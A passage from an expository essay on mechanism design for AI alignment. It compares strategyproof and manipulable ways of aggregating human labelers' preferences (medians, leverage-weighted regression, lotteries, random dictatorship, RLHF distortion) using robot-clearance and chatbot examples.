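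People who want more than the outcome report 10, and people who want less report 0. If everyone has equal weight, the outcome must then be 10 times the share of people who want more, unless it equals somebody's ideal, in which case she adjusts her report to keep it there. With n people, the outcome is therefore the median of their ideals and fixed votes at 10/n, 20/n and so on, up to 10(n − 1)/n. For three people with ideals of 1, 2 and 6, the fixed votes are at 3.33 and 6.67, and the median of all five numbers is 3.33.

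This is one of Moulin's strategyproof rules. A developer could ask people for their ideals, add those two fixed votes, and get 3.33 metres without anybody lying. Averaging exaggerated reports does better than the ordinary median here, but it can't do better than a strategyproof rule that gives the same result. The strategyproof rule is also safer to run, because under averaging two of the three demonstrators would steer straight at pedestrians.

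The good result depends on the limits. If the upper limit is between 6 and 18 metres, the equilibrium distance is a third of it. A limit of 9 metres happens to reproduce the honest average exactly, but a limit above 12 metres does worse than the median. At 18 metres or more, the third person gets her 6 metres and the total error is 41.

Averaging serves other groups badly even with a limit of 10. Suppose two people want 0 metres and one wants 3.33. If the third shows 10, the average is 3.33, exactly what she wants, and the total squared error is three times the minimum. The median's error is only 1.5 times the minimum. With n people, the error at the equilibrium of averaging can be n times the minimum, while the median's is never more than twice the minimum.

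The prediction also requires people to guess correctly which side of their ideal the average will land on. If only the third person exaggerates, the error is 19.33, which is larger than when everyone exaggerates.

Renault and Trannoy were mainly interested in minorities. They say that average voting protects a minority if its outcome is closer to the minority's median ideal than the outcome of majority voting. This happens if the minority has enough weight, or if the majority's choice is unfavorable enough to the minority. In the robot example, the third person is the minority, and averaging raises the distance from 2 metres to 3.33.

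### The price of an honest regression

The median's worst-case ratio of 2 applies to a single number. For a function, such as a clearance that depends on pavement width, the best worst-case ratio known before September 2026 for a deterministic strategyproof rule was n, the number of people, but nobody had shown that the ratio must exceed 2. Huang and colleagues closed the gap between 2 and n that month.

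As in the earlier pavement example, each person cares about one prediction and can lie only about the value she wants there. The rule fits a linear function with d coefficients. For example, a + b × width has d = 2. The approximation ratio compares the rule's total squared error with that of a least-squares fit to the true values.

Their deterministic rule chooses the coefficients β that minimize

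$$\sum_{i} \sqrt{\tau_i}\;|y_i - x_i^\top \beta|$$

where xᵢ lists person i's features and yᵢ is the value she reports. Her *leverage* τᵢ is the amount by which her own prediction would move in an ordinary least-squares fit if she raised her report by 1. Someone on the only wide pavement has a leverage near 1, while someone on one of many similar pavements has a leverage near 0. The leverages depend only on the features, so the rule keeps the guarantee of least absolute error, even against coalitions.

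The ratio is at most d + 1. The list of errors is r* for least squares and r̂ for this rule. If the coefficients are unrestricted, the proof has three steps.

1. Split r̂ into a part that no choice of coefficients could remove and a part that another choice could. The first part is exactly r*, so it contributes the minimum total error.
2. The second part is no longer than W(r̂), the weighted sum that the rule minimizes, because an error of 1 for person i adds at most √τᵢ to its length. Least squares was also available to the rule, so W(r̂) is at most W(r*).
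3. The leverages add up to d. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, W(r*) is at most √d times the length of r*.

Squaring the lengths and adding the two parts gives

$$\|\hat r\|^2 \le \|r^*\|^2 + d\,\|r^*\|^2 = (d+1)\,\|r^*\|^2$$

A robot that adjusts its clearance to pavement width therefore has at most three times the minimum error, whether 10 people or 10,000 teach it. Huang and colleagues credit ChatGPT with deriving this guarantee for the weighting they proposed. The proof is short enough to check by hand.

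No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a total squared error below twice the minimum. An example with two people shows why this loss is hard to avoid. Suppose the rule takes the median of their two reports and a fixed vote at 2 metres. If they want 1 and 3 metres, the rule picks 2, which gives the minimum total squared error of 2. But if they want 11 and 13, it picks 11, and the error is 4, twice the minimum. Moving the fixed vote doesn't solve the problem, because some pair of people will always both want values on the same side of it.

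### What randomization buys

A lottery over strategyproof rules, with odds fixed in advance, can't improve on d + 1 either. Under such a lottery, nobody could have gained by misreporting, even after learning which rule was drawn. The welfare loss falls only if honesty just has to be best on average before the draw. The size of the loss then depends on how people's dissatisfaction grows with the error in their prediction.

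If dissatisfaction is proportional to the error, the best achievable ratio is

$$2 - \frac{1}{\lceil d/2 \rceil + 1}$$

where the brackets round up. The ratio is 1.5 for one or two coefficients and about 1.83 for ten, compared with 11 for the deterministic rule. It never reaches 2.

The lottery described earlier achieves this. It matches the reports of b randomly drawn people exactly and fits the rest by least squares. The draw is more likely to pick groups with varied features. Suppose person i lies by δ. She is drawn with probability τᵢ × b/d, and then her prediction is wrong by δ. If she isn't drawn, her lie can still pull the fit toward her ideal, but averaged over all draws this improves her prediction by at most τᵢ × δ × (d − b)/d. The expected harm is at least as large as the expected gain if b is at least d/2. Drawing more than d/2 people only reduces accuracy, since the worst-case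 ratio is (d + 1)/(d − b + 1), which rises with b. If d is odd, a coin toss sets b to one of the two whole numbers nearest d/2.

For a single number, this is the earlier coin toss between the average and a randomly chosen report. In the robot example, the average has an error of 14. Copying one of the three people gives an error of 26, 17 or 41, which averages 28. The coin toss therefore has an expected error of 21, which is worse than the median's 17.

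In fact, copying a random person always gives exactly twice the minimum error on average, so this lottery's ratio is 1.5 for every group. The median's ratio is

$$1 + \left(\frac{\text{median} - \text{average}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)^2$$

so the lottery is better only if the median and the average are more than about 0.71 standard deviations apart. Its advantage is insurance against very lopsided groups, and other groups pay for that insurance.

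If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the error, no strategyproof lottery has a ratio below d + 1. The proof uses d + 1 people whose predictions must add up to zero although their true values add up to t. Least squares spreads the error evenly, for a total squared error of t²/(d + 1). If any one of them lowered her report by t, the reports would fit perfectly, and a rule with any finite ratio would have to match them exactly. Strategyproofness then determines how much her expected loss must grow as her report rises from there to her true value. Averaged over many similar groups, these losses add up to t², which is d + 1 times the minimum.

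Huang and colleagues also show that a suitable lottery beats d + 1 for every other power of the error. But the lottery works only if the designer knows the power, everybody shares it, and the coefficients are unrestricted. The deterministic rule works for any power, even if the designer requires, for example, that clearance never shrink as pavements get wider.

### What random dictatorship loses

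In regression each person cares about one prediction, but all of a chatbot's users share one policy. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure how much welfare random dictatorship loses in that situation. They define welfare as the improvement over answering every question by a coin flip.

Their Proposition 3 says that the worst case has no limit. Whatever odds the designer fixes, there are groups for which random dictatorship achieves as small a share of the best possible welfare as one likes. (The earlier guarantee of 1/k assumed that no reward is negative. Compared with a coin flip, a response that somebody dislikes is worth less than nothing to her.)

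To see why, consider a single question with two possible responses, where 80% of people prefer the one that is best for the group. Random dictatorship gives that response 80% of the time, so it achieves 60% of the possible improvement over a coin flip. Suppose instead that only 30% prefer the best response but care about it far more than the others do. Random dictatorship then gives it 30% of the time and achieves −40%, which is worse than a coin flip. This happened in the grants example, where welfare was −0.09 instead of 0.23. When a system faces many questions, gains on some can cancel losses on others and leave almost no overall improvement over a coin flip.

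The results on real preferences are much better. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted reward weights to people's choices in four settings and computed the loss for a lottery with equal odds. The majority margin is the share of people on the larger side of a question minus the share on the smaller side.

| Setting | Features | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 5 | 15.7% | 0.66 |
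| Language-model answers, 2,387 annotators | 15 | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Who should receive donated food, 19 participants | 7 | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 41.8% | 0.41 |

Their formulas imply that the share of welfare achieved is an average of these margins over all questions, weighted by how much is at stake for the group. A margin counts as negative if the majority prefers the worse response. If every majority were right and the stakes were unrelated to the margins, the losses would be 34%, 40%, 48% and 59%. The measured losses are 14 to 18 percentage points lower. So people in these groups tend to agree on the better answer when the stakes are highest, which is the opposite of the pattern that makes random dictatorship fail.

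Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that participants in the kidney and food settings mostly want the same things but differ in how much they want them. The food result shows that a lottery can still lose considerable welfare despite this agreement. Two people who both favor poor neighborhoods and short trips can choose differently between a poor, distant recipient and a richer one nearby.

The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable. The researchers estimated 20 weights per person from about 69 choices. In a test on 200 participants, the fitted weights correctly predicted only 60% of held-out choices. Their log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.69 from giving every option a 50% chance. Errors in the estimates make people seem to disagree more than they do, so the true welfare loss may well be lower. For kidneys, with about 480 choices per person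 and five weights, the predictions were right 88% of the time. The researchers also recomputed welfare on random samples of participants of different sizes. This tests whether the result depends on who took part, but not whether each person's weights are accurate.

The lottery spreads welfare more evenly than the other methods tested, at least when people choose consistently, but some participants still end up worse off than they would with coin flips.

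The paper doesn't report results for a simple majority vote on each question, which is also strategyproof. A majority vote would avoid all the losses the lottery incurs when it follows a mistaken minority. On questions where an intense minority should win, it would do even worse than the lottery, because it would never give the better response. Since the majority seems to be right on most of the important questions in these data, a majority vote would probably lose less welfare overall.

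### Honest RLHF loses welfare too

All these losses are measured against the best possible policy, but a developer who gives up strategyproofness still doesn't get that policy. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much welfare can be lost by training on comparisons even when every labeler is honest.

They assume that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with differences in value multiplied by η. People choose more consistently when η is higher. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value its policy achieves, so again 1 is perfect.

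Suppose 10% of people value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 90% value A at 0 and B at 0.044. With η = 5, the first group picks A 99% of the time, and the second picks B about 55% of the time. A and B then each win half of all comparisons, although A is worth 0.1 on average and B about 0.04. If one response like A ties with many like B, even a random choice among them will rarely pick the one like A.

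Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

At η = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average value, even with unlimited data and everyone reporting honestly. Collecting several comparisons from each person doesn't remove this bound for RLHF or Nash learning from human feedback.

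Nash learning achieves this bound. For large η, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high, even when the policy may drift freely from its base model. When the developers limit that drift, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with η, and it is unbounded if the two responses in a comparison aren't sampled independently. Nash learning's guarantee stays the same in all these cases.

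Gölz and colleagues measure value from 0, while Wojtowicz and colleagues measure it from a coin flip, so their percentages aren't comparable. But together, the two papers make strategyproofness seem less harmful to welfare. Under the conditions that make pooled RLHF equivalent to random dictatorship, RLHF has the same losses of 16% to 42%, so choosing the strategyproof rule doesn't reduce welfare any further.

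Developers could reduce the honest loss by learning how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, if the preferences have a suitable structure. The time someone takes to answer can also indicate how strong her preference is. But labelers can fake both their comparisons and their response times, for example by clicking faster once they learn that quick answers count as strong preferences.

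### The rules side by side

In this table, n is the number of people and d is the number of coefficients in the function. Squared-error losses are given as multiples of the minimum.

| Rule | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Welfare loss | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of one number | Nobody gains by lying, alone or in a group | Each person has one ideal and prefers values closer to it | At most 2 times the minimum error | One value per person |
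| Average with limits on reports | One predictable equilibrium, with lying | People guess correctly which way to exaggerate | Up to n times the minimum error | One value per person |
| Absolute error weighted by leverage | Nobody gains, alone or in a group | Each person cares about one prediction | At most d + 1 times the minimum error | Public features and one value per person |
| Lottery that matches some reports exactly | Nobody gains on average | Dissatisfaction is proportional to the error, and coefficients are unrestricted | Less than 2 times the minimum error | Public features and one value per person |
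| Random dictatorship | Nobody gains alone | The odds are fixed before the reports | Unlimited in the worst case, 16% to 42% in four datasets | What each person would choose |
| Majority vote on each question | Nobody gains alone | Two responses per question, and rewards add up | Large if an intense minority should win | Each person's choice on every question |
| Pessimistic median | Gains shrink as each labeler answers more comparisons | Features vary independently, rewards are linear | Small only if most people are on the same side as the average on every feature | Often thousands of comparisons from each identified labeler |
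| Pooled RLHF | Gains shrink as more labelers take part | Training matches deployment, and answers are in proportion | Same as random dictatorship if labelers are decisive | Anonymous comparisons |
| VCG payments | Nobody gains alone | People can put a price on outcomes and pay it | None, measured in money | Everyone's values, and the outcome without each person |

### When a manipulable rule is the better choice

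For the robot's distance, whether the average or the median is better depends on how likely people are to lie. Suppose only the third person might lie, with probability q. Without a limit on reports, the average has an expected error of 14 + 27q, which is lower than the median's 17 only if q is below 11%. If reports can't exceed 10 metres, the average is better as long as q is below 56%. A limit that keeps one lie from doing much damage can therefore make it reasonable to rely on people's honesty.

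The case for a manipulable rule is stronger when a minority cares much more than the majority. In the grants example, the median is certain to choose the wrong side. Averaging the reported weights, with every report limited to between −1 and 1, chooses the right side if everyone is honest, and still does until about 36% of the mildly annoyed users exaggerate as far as they can. They have little reason to exaggerate, since each would gain only 0.2 if the chatbot switched from saying as much as possible about grants to saying as little as possible. If all of them exaggerate, the average becomes a majority vote, and the result is no worse than the median's.

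Large groups also reduce the need for exact strategyproofness. Under the conditions described earlier, one of 1,000 labelers can gain at most about 0.0003 units per question by exaggerating in pooled RLHF. A small dislike of lying outweighs that gain. If demonstrating a false route would make couriers deliver late, they may also be honest under a rule that an idle labeler would exploit.

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a method for developers who trust the reports. It maximizes total welfare while requiring that nobody get less than under random dictatorship. If the reports are honest, the group usually gains over random dictatorship and nobody loses. But the method gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum, so it rewards people for seeming badly off, as MaxMin-RLHF does.

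The argument for strategyproofness is strongest in small groups with a lot at stake, and wherever an organized interest can coordinate many reports, although most strategyproof rules only prevent people from gaining by lying on their own. Total welfare also doesn't capture the burden a manipulable rule places on people who refuse to lie, which is much like the burden on honest applicants in strategic classification. If the second demonstrator shows the 2 metres she really wants while the other two exaggerate, the robot keeps 4 metres instead of 3.33, and her loss rises from about 1.8 to 4.
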